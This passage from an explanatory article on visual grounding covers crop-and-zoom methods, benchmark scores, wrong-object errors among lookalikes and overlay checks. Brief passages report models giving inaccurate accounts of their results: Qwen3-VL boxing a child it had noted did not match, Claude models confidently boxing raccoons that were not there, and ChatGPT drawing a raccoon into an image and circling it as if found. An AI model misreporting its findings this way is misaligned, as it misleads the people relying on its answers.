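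A crop can contain the target but leave out the context needed to identify it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet cell, which looks like every other cell and can be identified only by its row and column headings. A tight crop cuts off those headings. A model asked to find "the third man to the left of the fountain" would have the same problem if the fountain were outside the crop.

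A wider crop protects against both problems but magnifies less. The method in *AdaGround* tries to balance the two by first having the model estimate the target's size. It makes the crop at least 16 times as wide as the target's shorter side, then enlarges it by up to four times so that the target should span three tokens. If the model correctly estimates that the man is 40 pixels wide, the crop is 640×640 pixels and is enlarged 2.4 times. If it estimated 80 pixels, the crop would be 1280 pixels wide and he would span only 1.5 tokens. If it estimated 20 pixels, he would span five tokens, but the crop would be 320 pixels wide and the first look would have to be within about 160 pixels of him.

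The comparison below comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, the screenshot benchmark on which VPSG made its small gains. The fixed crop is a 1288×728-pixel window, enlarged to twice its width and height. The full method runs both the fixed crop and the size-based crop on every question. If the two answers differ, it has the model choose between them. It tries again if the model does not confirm the answer.

| Method on ScreenSpot-Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
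|---|---|---|
| One look at the whole screen | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Fixed crop around the first answer | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Full *AdaGround* method | 66.2% | 75.9% |
| At least one of the two crops gives a correct answer | 68.9% | 78.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the fixed crop. Sizing the crop to the target did no better on its own, and with the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 59.6%, about four points below the fixed crop. Each crop succeeds on some questions where the other fails, so using both helps. The full method processes 6 to 12 times as many visual tokens as a single look, which is a lot of extra computation for the last two or three points. With the smaller model, both crops failed on about three questions in ten.

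Zooming can lower accuracy on larger targets. On ScreenSpot-v2, a companion benchmark whose median target is 85 pixels on its shorter side, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 91.9% with the fixed crop and 92.1% with a single look. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) reports 91.6% on the same benchmark when its system always zooms and 94.5% when it zooms only on targets that seem to need it. *V2P* (2026) explains that most targets in ScreenSpot-v2 are large enough for an imprecise click to land on them, so a second look has little to correct. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) uses uncertainty instead of size to decide when to zoom, taking several answers to the same question and zooming when they disagree. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it improved accuracy by 12.5 points on icons and 11.1 on text.

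### Whether the crop makes a difference

A model that requests crops and answers correctly may not have needed the crops. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sometimes replacing every crop with a black image of the same size.

The benchmark has 300 questions about small details in crowded street scenes, bookcases, shop shelves, maps and scanned documents. A question might ask for the title of one book or the colour of one person's clothes. Nearly all the targets cover at most 1% of the picture. Nine models answered under four conditions: with the question alone, with the whole picture, with a tool for requesting crops, and with the same tool returning only black images. The table gives results for three of the models.

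| Model | Question only | Whole picture, no crops | Black crops | Real crops | Crops requested per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reasoning | 5.7% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 1.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly used what the crops contained, since it did slightly worse with black crops than with no crops at all. GPT-5.4 requested three times as many crops as Gemini and gained less than half as much. Chen and colleagues attribute this to long searches that often fail to reach the right place. This is the same problem as a wrong first look, repeated many times. Qwen3-VL-235B usually stopped after one or two crops.

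Cropping also makes models miss some questions they would otherwise get right. Chen and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without the cropping tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 129 questions right only with crops and 15 right only without them. For Qwen3-VL-235B the counts were 26 and 17, a net gain of only nine questions.

People found the questions hard too. The majority answer of three people was correct on 63% of the questions, and at least one of the three was correct on 74.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 56% is therefore closer to human performance than it looks, and newer models may already do better than people.

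Chen and colleagues ran the same test on V*, the small-detail benchmark that Ge and colleagues used to compare answers with boxes. All nine models still scored between 76% and 87% with black crops, and between 92% and 97% with real ones. A high V* score with a crop tool is therefore weak evidence that a model can search a picture. This problem affects Ge and colleagues' experiment less, because they shrank the photographs until the models could no longer rely on the whole view.

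In *VisualNeedle*, crops more than tripled Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on questions about tiny targets in crowded surroundings. The benchmark scores answers, not coordinates, so it doesn't measure how well the models would have boxed what they found.

### Current scores on ScreenSpot-Pro

ScreenSpot-Pro gives a model a screenshot of professional desktop software, such as a drawing or engineering program, and an instruction that refers to one button, icon or menu item. The model has to return a point inside that item's true box. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), the screenshots go up to 5120×2880 pixels. Wang and colleagues put the median target at 24 pixels on its shorter side, which is three-quarters of the width of a 32-pixel token at full resolution.

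Scores have risen quickly. The older figures below are from the comparison by Wang and colleagues, and the Qwen3.5 figure is from *BiGrounder* (2026). The result for GPT-5.5 with cropping is from a list of published scores in *MHVF* (2026). The other three are from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% |
| Claude's first computer-use model, 2024 | 17.1% |
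| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, no tools | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with coarse-to-fine cropping | 87.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 92.7% |

OpenAI measured the Claude figure on Mythos, the same model as Fable but with fewer safeguards. The list in *MHVF* has no score for GPT-5.5 without cropping, so it is unclear how much of the 87.9% is due to the zoom. Newer models are in use, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but nobody seems to have published ScreenSpot-Pro scores for them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes better computer use in general terms.

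GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to only about 115 misses among the 1,581 targets, without a crop tool. Its high input limit probably helps. A 5120×2880 screen needs 14,400 tokens, less than half of what the "original" detail level allows, so every screenshot in the benchmark can go in at full resolution. If OpenAI used that setting, GPT-6 Astra hit most of the targets even though more than half of them spanned less than one token. In that case, the three-token threshold for Qwen3-VL is a limit of that model, not of visual tokens in general.

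A crowded drawing may still be harder than a crowded screen. Icons and buttons have sharp edges, often contain text, and tend to be in the same places across programs, while the man with the flag could be anywhere among dozens of similar figures. ScreenSpot-Pro also requires a point, which is easier to get right than a box when the target is small.

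## Many similar objects and the box on the wrong one

More pixels help a model see each figure in the crowd, but they don't show which one is meant. Suppose the man with the flag also wears a striped shirt, a red hat and glasses, and nineteen other men in the street wear striped shirts. Even if the picture is enlarged until every man fills hundreds of visual tokens and every stripe is sharp, a model asked for "the man in the striped shirt with the red hat and glasses" still has to choose one man out of twenty. If it picks the man next to the right one, who has a red hat but no glasses, the box may fit that man perfectly, so that the only error is the choice of object.

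In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,402 multiple-choice questions about single objects in dense scenes, such as the colour of one particular pillow. The average target shared its picture with about 48 other objects of its category. They then cropped the original picture around each target, so that the target kept all its pixels, filled more of the image and had fewer similar objects around it. Thirteen open models averaged 39.5% accuracy on the whole pictures, 48.2% on crops 768 pixels wide and 48.9% on crops 512 pixels wide. The same models average 76.2% on three ordinary image benchmarks.

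The last comparison is only approximate because the ordinary benchmarks use different questions, and a tight window can cut off a landmark that the description mentions. Still, about three-quarters of the gap remained after the target was enlarged.

Another of their experiments kept the target the same size and changed only its surroundings. They greyed out everything outside a window centred on the target, and accuracy generally rose as the window shrank and fewer lookalikes stayed visible. Because greying also shows the model roughly where to look, they ran a second test in which they painted out some of the lookalikes and left the rest of the picture unchanged. Accuracy improved again.

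### What the choice requires

Picking the right man takes at least three abilities, and a model can fail at any of them.

He is the only man with both the red hat and the glasses, so the model has to attach those features to the same person, which psychologists call feature binding. In an enlarged picture the hat and the glasses fall in different visual tokens, and a token's position doesn't show which hat belongs to which face. After a brief look at a crowded scene, people may also report a red hat on a man who was wearing a blue hat and a red scarf, a binding mistake called an illusory conjunction.

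Mundra and colleagues test binding directly by asking a model for a feature of one described object. The best model on their real photographs, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, answered 52.8% correctly. Six people who had not worked on the benchmark averaged 89.3%, and always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%. Models got a pillow's type wrong in 26.2% of questions but its colour wrong in 78.0%. Describing the wrong pillow would produce this pattern, since a neighbouring pillow may well be the same type but a different colour.

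Choosing the wrong object explains only part of these failures. When Mundra and colleagues outlined the target instead of describing it, accuracy rose by 6.0 to 25.5 points, depending on the model. No model got above about 65%, so the models often misread the object's features even when it was outlined for them.

The model also has to compare candidates, and this gets harder with numbers even if each comparison is fairly reliable. If it wrongly accepts a man who doesn't fit with probability e, and judges each of n wrong men independently, then

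P(at least one wrong man seems to fit) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.02, the probability is 8% when there are four wrong men and 32% when there are nineteen. A real model doesn't check people one by one, but the calculation shows why a model that does well with five similar objects can do badly with twenty.

Many descriptions use relations, such as "the third man from the left". The model has to identify the men in the row, put them in order and count. If it misses one who is half hidden, it boxes the next man along. In an example from *EGM* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B was asked for the "girl third from right front row" and boxed the second girl.

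Vision-language models count poorly in crowded images, which suggests they are also likely to box the wrong object. Mundra and colleagues asked models how many objects fitted a description. Averaged across models, the answer was exactly right 35% of the time when the true number was three, 29% when it was five and 3% when it was seven. The models counted an average of 2.3 too few with seven objects and 9.6 too few with fourteen. When nothing fitted the description, they correctly answered zero only a third of the time. They often counted lookalikes instead, and a model that made the same mistake when asked for a box would draw it around a lookalike.

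### Visual search in people and models

Psychologists have long used visual search experiments to study how people find one object among many. The participant looks for a target among distractors, and the experimenter varies the number of distractors and measures how long the search takes.

A red square among blue squares stands out immediately, and adding more blue squares hardly slows people down. This effect, called pop-out, appears when a single feature, such as colour, separates the target from everything else. If the display contains both blue squares and red circles, no single feature identifies the red square, and search time grows steadily with the number of items. In 1980, Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed the classic explanation that people register simple features across the whole scene at once but need attention, which moves from item to item, to join those features into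 objects.

By this account, the man with the flag is easy to find if no one else in the street has one. Without the flag, he is one of twenty men in striped shirts, and a searcher has to inspect them.

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on models, mainly GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B. Response time means little for a model, so they measured whether accuracy fell as they added distractors. Each image was 400×400 pixels. In one version of the task, the model named the quarter of the image that held the target, so guessing would score 25%. In the other, it gave the target's coordinates. For comparison, 90 people did the same searches with limited viewing time.

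The target in the first experiment was a circle larger than the others, which numbered up to 49. When the size difference was greatest, GPT-4o found the target in 83% of trials, and its accuracy did not change with the number of circles, as in human pop-out. When the target was only a little larger than the rest, its accuracy averaged 43% and fell as the number of circles grew.

The second experiment hid a "2" among up to 99 "5"s, or the reverse, with every digit rotated at random. When the target also had its own colour, GPT-4o scored 85% at every set size, and the correlation between its accuracy and the number of distractors was 0.02. Its accuracy fell as digits were added when all the digits had the same colour (a correlation of −0.27) and when only the combination of shape and colour identified the target (−0.24). With the distinct colour, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 68% and Llama 55%.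 GPT-4o and Claude gave precise coordinates when the target had its own colour, but otherwise their coordinates were further from the target as digits were added.

These results resemble human search, but they don't prove that binding is the cause. Telling a rotated 2 from a rotated 5 takes finer vision than telling red from blue, and if a model has a small chance of misreading each digit, its accuracy will fall as digits are added. The circle results support this explanation, because size is a single feature, yet GPT-4o's accuracy still fell with more circles when the size difference was small.

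Burden and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of the same-colour digit search, each with at most 49 distractors. Accuracy improved, even on displays with 50 to 99 distractors and on a search for a T among Ls, but it never matched accuracy on pop-out searches. It did not improve on the search that combined shape with colour. The model seems to have got better at telling shapes apart without learning to combine features in general.

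### Searches that take several steps

*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on comparing objects and following relations, with 200 images in each main test. One evaluator from the team scored between 99.5% and 100%. A single person is a weak human baseline, but the tasks are plainly easy for people.

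In the comparison task, the model saw an object made of several shapes and had to decide whether a second image showed the same object, possibly moved, rotated or resized as a whole. No model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini improved by 12 to 17 points when the shapes were not joined together, or when the object didn't move between the two images.

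The relation task was a scavenger hunt on a grid of coloured shapes. Each shape had a label naming another shape, so a blue square might be labelled "red circle". The model started at a given shape, followed the labels for two, three or four steps and named the colour of the last shape. With eleven colours, guessing would be right about 9% of the time. Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than guessing.

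In the 20 Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that the researchers read closely, every mistake came partway through the search, when the model confused a shape with a nearby one of similar colour, form or label. These are wrong-object errors, and each one misdirects the rest of the search. Reading the labels wasn't the main obstacle, since o4-mini read a single label correctly in 20 out of 20 trials. About 30% of the time, the wrong shape led to one that wasn't in the grid. A person would take that as a sign to go back, but the researchers didn't see any model do so.

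A third task asked which component a wire led to. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27%, compared with about 14% for guessing. Scores rose when each wire had its own colour, because the model could then match the two ends without tracing the line between them. Finding "the boy flying the red kite" in a crowded drawing could similarly require tracing the string to the right pair of hands.

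### When part of the description is enough

Models score above 90% on RefCOCO partly because its expressions, which average under four words, seldom require telling many similar objects apart. Dong and colleagues replaced every expression with "the one", which doesn't describe the target, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B still boxed the right object 35.1% of the time. When they scrambled the words of the real expressions, the model's accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 82.8%.

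Ref-Adv is designed to make such shortcuts fail. Every picture has at least three objects of the target's category, and at least one of the others is a hard distractor, which fits only part of the description. In the crowded street, the man with the red hat and no glasses is a hard distractor. About a fifth of the descriptions use negation, such as "the man not wearing glasses". Three annotators had to agree that each description was correct and unambiguous, and only 18.7% of the descriptions written by a language model were kept.

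Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.3% on Ref-Adv when prompted to reason first, and scrambling the words in the descriptions lowered that to 41.5%. Dong and colleagues read this drop as evidence that the benchmark requires real understanding of the description. A second check is less convincing, because deleting one detail from each description lowered accuracy by only 6.4 points, compared with 4.7 on RefCOCO. If every detail were needed, removing one should leave two objects that fit equally well, and accuracy should fall much further. Either many descriptions still contained more detail than necessary, or the model was not using the deleted details.

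For some of the models tested on Ref-Adv, a segmentation program outlined and numbered the objects, and the model only had to name a number. GPT-4o scored 52.3% this way when answering directly and 63.7% when reasoning first. Some of its errors may come from bad outlines, but none come from the model writing wrong coordinates.

### How the errors divide

The number of a model's errors that come from similar objects depends on the pictures and on who sorts the errors. Zhan and colleagues collected cases where InternVL-3-8B failed on RefCOCO (IoU below 0.5). They showed each one, with the true and predicted boxes marked, to three other models, which assigned it to one of five causes. One cause was a complex description, meaning one with relations, ordinals or several conditions, in a picture with several similar objects that could be confused.

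| Cause of the failure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex description, similar candidates | 62.8% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| Simple description, ambiguous picture or very similar objects | 35.9% | 21.7% | 17.9% |
| Small object | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Wrong label in the benchmark | 0.6% | 11.0% | 27.6% |
| Other | 0.3% | 17.5% | 7.5% |

The three judges attributed an average of 52.8% of failures to complex descriptions (the first row), and each found this to be the largest cause. They disagreed widely about the rest. Gemini 3 Pro attributed more than a quarter of the failures to errors in the benchmark's labels, while GPT-4 almost never did. If Gemini 3 Pro was right, complex descriptions caused about 65% of the failures that were the model's fault.

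Few of the failures in the table come from small objects, because RefCOCO contains almost none. Dong and colleagues found that the square root of a target's area in RefCOCO ranges from 105 to 607 pixels, compared with 49 for the man with the flag. The table therefore describes ordinary photographs, and in a large crowded picture many more failures would come from small size. InternVL-3-8B answers about 90% of RefCOCO questions correctly, so complex descriptions cause it to fail on only 5% or 6% of all the questions.

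Cui and colleagues sorted errors by IoU instead of asking a judge, and found that wrong-object errors made up less than half of the total for every model. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a model can also draw a loose box after reading a complex description.

In *Reaching Is Not Finding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a drone flies over a scanned city to find an object from a description such as "the white car parked on Staffordshire Street in front of Donegal". After the drone stops, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters receives a straight-down view of an area 100 metres square, on which a program has used a map to outline and name the landmarks in the description. The model draws a box around the object it picks. The drone flies to the centre of the box and succeeds if it ends up within 20 metres of the target.

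The target was fully in view in 3,335 test searches, and the system failed in 981 (29%). In 80% of the failures, the box was on another object of the same category. Most of these boxes, which made up 56% of all failures, were on or beside one of the landmarks, so the model had found the right street or car park but chosen the wrong car. In another 18% of the failures, the box was on a different kind of object or on bare ground. In the remaining 2%, the model wrongly reported that the target was not visible.

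This breakdown probably misses some wrong-object errors, because a box on the next car in a row is usually within 20 metres of the correct one and counts as a success. Li and colleagues note that a street often contains several objects that match the description, so the breakdown may also count some reasonable choices as errors.

The system succeeded on 62.0% of descriptions with counting or ordinal words, compared with 71.9% of the others. In one case, the model gave up on finding a grey house "8 houses to the left of the Hilderstone House", although the house was in view.

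Poor resolution doesn't seem to explain most of these failures. The model received each view shrunk to 448 pixels across, so a car 4.5 metres long was about 20 pixels long. But in a separate test, raising the input size from 224 to 1000 pixels increased the share of targets located within 20 metres by only 4 percentage points. Asking again on a crop around the first answer didn't correct a wrong choice either. Li and colleagues also had the model choose from about ten numbered candidates. When the target was among them, the model picked it only 34% to 41% of the time.

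### Whether larger models or longer reasoning help

Zhan and colleagues argue that small models do worse than large ones at this task because of weaker language understanding rather than weaker vision. Their main evidence is that larger models solve many of the problems that InternVL-3-8B fails. The 78-billion-parameter version of the same model succeeded on 42.6% of the cases that InternVL-3-8B had failed because of complex descriptions.

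This evidence has two problems. The first is that the test contains only cases that one model failed, so almost any other model will look better on it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 57.3% of the cases the 8-billion-parameter model failed, but it scores 85.2% on RefCOCO overall, below that model's 89.6%. On all of RefCOCO, the 78-billion version of InternVL-3 leads the 8-billion version by only 1.8 points.

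The second problem is that the two InternVL-3 models have different vision encoders. According to Mundra and colleagues, the encoder has about 6 billion parameters in versions with 38 billion parameters or more, and about 300 million in smaller versions. Any advantage of the larger models could therefore come from better vision. Zhan and colleagues based their assumption that the encoder stays the same on the Qwen models, which it fits better.

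To fix this, they taught small models to reason before answering. They had a large commercial model write a short explanation of how to find each target, trained the small models on these explanations, and then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on the RefCOCO tests rose from 87.8% to 91.4%, slightly above the 235-billion-parameter version's 90.5%.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reasoning itself. When the researchers stopped the trained models from writing any reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model kept only 0.8 points of its 3.6-point gain, but the 4-billion model kept 3.5 of its 3.8 points and the 2-billion model kept 5.1 of its 6.0. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the training and did not depend on writing out the reasoning.

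Reasoning makes a larger difference on Ref-Adv, where the descriptions require more of it. The table shows the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 on a public set of 1,142 cases. Each Qwen3-VL model has one version that answers directly and another trained to reason first. Qwen3.5 was tested only with reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Direct, 7 or more distractors | With reasoning, 7 or more distractors |
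|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41.9% | 57.6% | 31.8% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.2% | 59.5% | 32.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.4% | 65.6% | 45.7% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57.3% | 67.1% | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | | 67.3% | | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | | 68.0% | | 56.6% |

The reasoning versions score 10 to 16 points higher than the direct versions, and they also do better when there are many distractors. Some of the gain must come from their different training, since telling the direct version of Qwen3-VL-8B to think first raised its score only from 47.2% to 52.3%, while the reasoning version scored 59.5%.

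Larger models do better, but only up to a point. Increasing the size from 4 to 32 billion parameters adds 8 points for the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL. Increasing it from 27 to 397 billion in Qwen3.5 adds 0.7 points, or about eight cases, and nothing when there are seven or more distractors. Newer models have not clearly moved past this level. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, measured 65.1% for Qwen3.6-35B and 64.7% for Gemma 4 31B on the same cases. They also report that a model that has picked a lookalike tends to repeat the mistake when asked again.

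In denser scenes, more reasoning helped some models but not others. On Mundra and colleagues' real photographs, GPT-5 scored 32.0% with minimal reasoning and 52.8% with medium. In a smaller comparison on 800 of their questions, Qwen3-VL-8B gained about five points with reasoning and Gemini 3.5 Flash about four. But Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 53.8% to 53.2% with high reasoning effort, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 46.2%, against 46.3% for the direct version. Larger models did not always score higher either. InternVL-3 with 78 billion parameters scored below the 38-billion version, although both use the larger vision encoder.

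The drone study also found that increasing model size helped little. After the same training, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion one by only half a point. In their study of road damage, Liu and colleagues noticed that some newer or more deliberate models wrote richer descriptions but drew less reliable boxes.

Reasoning probably helps a model work out what the description requires and check each condition in turn, which is most of the difficulty when there are five candidates and one is a near match. It helps less when the model has already attached the glasses to the wrong man, because every later step builds on that mistake. GPT-5's large gain suggests that some models can also use reasoning to examine the image more carefully. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the levelling-off at 68% applies to the strongest current models.

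## Drawing the predicted box on the image to check it

If a model draws a box around the wrong man in a striped shirt, the four coordinates alone don't show the mistake. The usual way to check is to have a program draw the predicted box, called an overlay, on the image that the coordinates refer to, and then compare what is inside the box with the request.

Drawing the box is very important in crowded pictures. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tests models on WaldoBench, where they have to locate one character who usually covers at most 0.1% of a dense scene. Claude Opus 4.8 located him correctly in 37.7% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 35.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26.4%, and their searches often got stuck among lookalikes. The paper's own method, which inspects several enlarged crops at once, reached 53.0%. These scores may overstate how precise the models are, because an answer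 counts as correct if the point lies within 5% of the true location. In the invented picture, 5% of the width is 192 pixels, so a point on the person next to the man with the flag would count as correct.

### Marks that come before the answer

Some methods help the model by drawing on the image before it answers. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) places marks on regions of the image. GPT-4V could then refer to a mark instead of working out a position, and its answers improved a lot. The predicted box is drawn only after the model answers, so it can't influence that answer.

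Marks don't help every model. In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B five candidate boxes for each RefCOCOg description, which included a correct one 97% of the time. The model chose correctly in 58.7% of cases when the candidates were numbered marks on the image, and in 76.0% when they were a list of coordinates. It scored 86.5% when it wrote its own box without any candidates. In a crowd of 40×60-pixel figures, marks also cover the people they number.

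### The procedure

1. **Keep the file.** Save the exact image the model received, because its coordinates refer to that copy.
2. **Convert the numbers.** Turn the answer into pixels of the original picture, undoing any crop, padding or resizing.
3. **Clamp to the picture.** Move any value outside the image to its edge, and record how far it moved. A grid value of 1001 moves by less than four pixels. If a faulty conversion puts the man's corner at (1125, 2813), clamping squashes his box into a flat line along the bottom edge and hides a clear sign of a frame error.
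4. **Draw a thin outline outside the box.** A line 2 pixels wide, with a gap of 2 pixels, leaves all of the man visible and stays clear of his neighbour, who starts 20 pixels away. Any label belongs in the margin.
5. **Look at the whole picture.** This shows whether the box is in the right part of the scene. On a screen 1280 pixels wide the man is only 13×20 pixels and the thin line almost vanishes, so this view needs a second, much larger frame around the area.
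6. **Look at an enlarged view.** A 320×180 window enlarged six times shows the man at 240×360 pixels, together with the people beside him.
7. **Describe the bare crop.** Cut the box out of the original, without the line, and ask someone who hasn't seen the request to write down what it shows. Then compare that description with the request, one detail at a time.

Sample code for drawing boxes is often unsuitable for small targets. Google Cloud's Python example draws a 4-pixel line inwards from the edge of the box, which would cover about 30% of the man. It also prints the label inside the box. The JavaScript version uses 20-pixel letters, which would run across the top third of his box, where his face is. This causes no problems in Google's own example, a photograph of socks in which one box is about 1,200 pixels wide.

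Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundingME*, also found that tiny objects need a separate crop. To build a benchmark, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe particular objects. For most pictures, they drew a red frame around the object on the full image. In the 8K pictures the objects were too small for that, so they sent only the crop and asked only about the object's own appearance. A crop also can't show whether a predicted box matches a relation such as "the third man from the left", which requires the wider view.

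The viewer also needs the unmarked original for comparison. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its judge both the original image and a copy marked with the model's points or boxes. The judge decides whether the model complied with a pointing request. It accepts marks on any plausibly relevant object, so it tests willingness to point more than accuracy.

Describing the crop without knowing the request matters because a viewer who knows it can talk themselves into a match. *GroundingME* includes an example of a model doing this. The request described a child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the only similar child wore short sleeves and blue shorts. In one attempt, Qwen3-VL-235B listed the differences and correctly returned no box. In another, it identified the same differences, reasoned that the description might be mistaken, and boxed the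 child anyway. People searching a crowd for something they expect to find are probably just as likely to accept a poor match.

### How each kind of error looks

| Error | Whole picture | Enlarged view | Blind description of the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame error | Several boxes are off by the same rule | The outline cuts across unrelated things | Half a cart and somebody's back |
| Loose box | The right area | The outline cuts off an arm or takes in a neighbour | A man with a white flag, partly missing |
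| Wrong-object error | Nothing looks odd | The outline fits one person neatly | A man holding a white umbrella |
| Empty box on background | Nothing looks odd in a dense scene | The outline fits nothing | Roof tiles |

A wrong-object error is the hardest of these to notice because the drawn box fits neatly around an object. The model may also draw a neat box around a lookalike when the target is absent, and the two overlays look the same. The only way to tell them apart is to search the rest of the image for the target.

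A case from *GroundingME* shows how easy a loose box is to recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a crop-and-zoom tool, was asked to find a girl squatting on a raft in an image 7680 pixels wide. Her true box is 98×82 pixels. Claude's was 170×130, cutting off the top quarter of her and extending about 70 pixels too far both left and down. The IoU is 0.24, a clear fail, but a person looking at the overlay would see that Claude had found her.

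Frame errors can be harder to diagnose. In the same picture collection, a green plastic stool has a true box of (544, 1102, 940, 1498), and GPT-5 answered (320, 600, 520, 760). Li and colleagues drew that answer twice, reading the numbers first as pixels and then as positions on a 0–999 grid, and neither box fit the stool. Answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 failed in the same way. Li and colleagues found no other format that worked and left all three models out of their main results.

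Multiplying every coordinate in GPT-5's answer by 1.83 gives a box with an IoU of 0.63, so GPT-5 may have located the stool correctly in a smaller copy of the image without scaling its coordinates back up. A scale fitted to a single object is weak evidence for this, though. Multiplying Claude's coordinates by 1.73 puts the top and bottom edges almost exactly right but leaves the box about 400 pixels too far left, perhaps on another stool.

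A speck drawn in the top-left corner of the image can be a refusal rather than a location error. One prompt in *Visual Grounding Safety* tells models to return dummy coordinates if they refuse for safety reasons: (0, 0) for a point and (0, 0, 1, 1) for a box.

### What the drawing leaves out

An overlay shows only the boxes a model gave, not the objects it missed. If a picture contains five white flags and the model boxes three perfectly, every crop passes the check even though two flags were missed. Meta recommends prompting the model to omit anything it can't find, so the answer doesn't show that an object was missed either.

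A careless viewer may also accept a lookalike. In the street with twenty striped shirts, a box on the man with the red hat and no glasses looks right at a glance. Checking each detail catches the mistake. If the description is vague, it also helps to look at the other candidates before accepting the first one that fits. Even careful people disagree about such cases. On 50 samples from *GroundingME*, agreement between annotators averaged 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

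The drawing itself can be wrong. In *Building a tool showing how Gemini Pro can return bounding boxes*, software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes a web page he built that sent a photograph to Gemini 1.5 Pro and drew the returned boxes on it, with grid lines from 0 to 1000 along both axes. Some boxes landed in the wrong place, and he suspected the model at first. But when he sent a screenshot of one photograph instead of the file, the boxes came back rotated.

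The cause was the orientation metadata in the iPhone photographs, which records which way up to display them. Gemini's service apparently ignored this metadata, so it processed an upside-down picture and returned some boxes rotated by 180 degrees. Willison fixed this by having the page redraw each photograph and export it as a new file before sending it.

In the invented picture, that fault would move the man's box from (600, 1500, 640, 1560) to (3200, 600, 3240, 660). The box would keep its size and shape, and a box at the exact centre wouldn't move. Testing the drawing code on a box typed in by hand wouldn't reveal the fault, because the drawing code is correct. The test has to include the model and use off-centre objects, which also expose other frame errors.

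### The raccoon with the ham radio

OpenAI released the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, Willison (2026) tested it by asking for a crowd scene in the style of the Waldo books that included a raccoon holding a ham radio (an amateur radio set).

Willison began with an older OpenAI model for comparison and couldn't find a raccoon in its picture. He then gave the picture to Claude Opus 4.7, which replied that there was at least one raccoon but that it was "very well hidden", although it had checked enlarged sections and admitted that it couldn't definitely spot one holding a radio. Willison attributes its certainty to the instruction card at the top left of the picture. In effect, Claude treated evidence that the puzzle should contain a raccoon as evidence that it did.

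Willison and Claude couldn't find a raccoon in the new model's first picture either. When Willison asked for the highest quality at 3840×2160 pixels, the picture had a raccoon at the bottom left that was quite easy to see.

In wahnfrieden's Hacker News thread *OpenAI Livestream*, a user called makira gave the first picture, 1402×1122 pixels, to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It cut the image into sections and reported a raccoon in the radio booth, with a box from (645, 475) to (680, 525), describing a dark-masked face, pointy ears and a light belly. When makira looked there, the figure seemed to be a human. After makira told it this, Claude searched again and boxed something beside a rubbish bin, from (340, 1005) to (400, 1060), which wasn't a raccoon either. Another user got a third location from GPT-5.4 and doubted it.

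On the 3840×2160 picture, Claude Code gave a box from (370, 1550) to (540, 1780), and makira confirmed that the raccoon was there. The raccoon covers about sixteen times the area of the man with the flag. Claude's wrong answers had been as specific as the right one, so the detail in its descriptions didn't show which box was correct, but looking at that part of the image did each time.

Then a user whom Willison calls rizaco gave ChatGPT one of the pictures where Willison had found no raccoon. The user asked it to circle the raccoon in red, or to put a cross through the whole image if there was none. ChatGPT returned a picture with a red circle around a raccoon holding a radio. Willison published an animation that switches between this version and the original, which has no raccoon in that place, so ChatGPT had drawn the animal as well as the circle.

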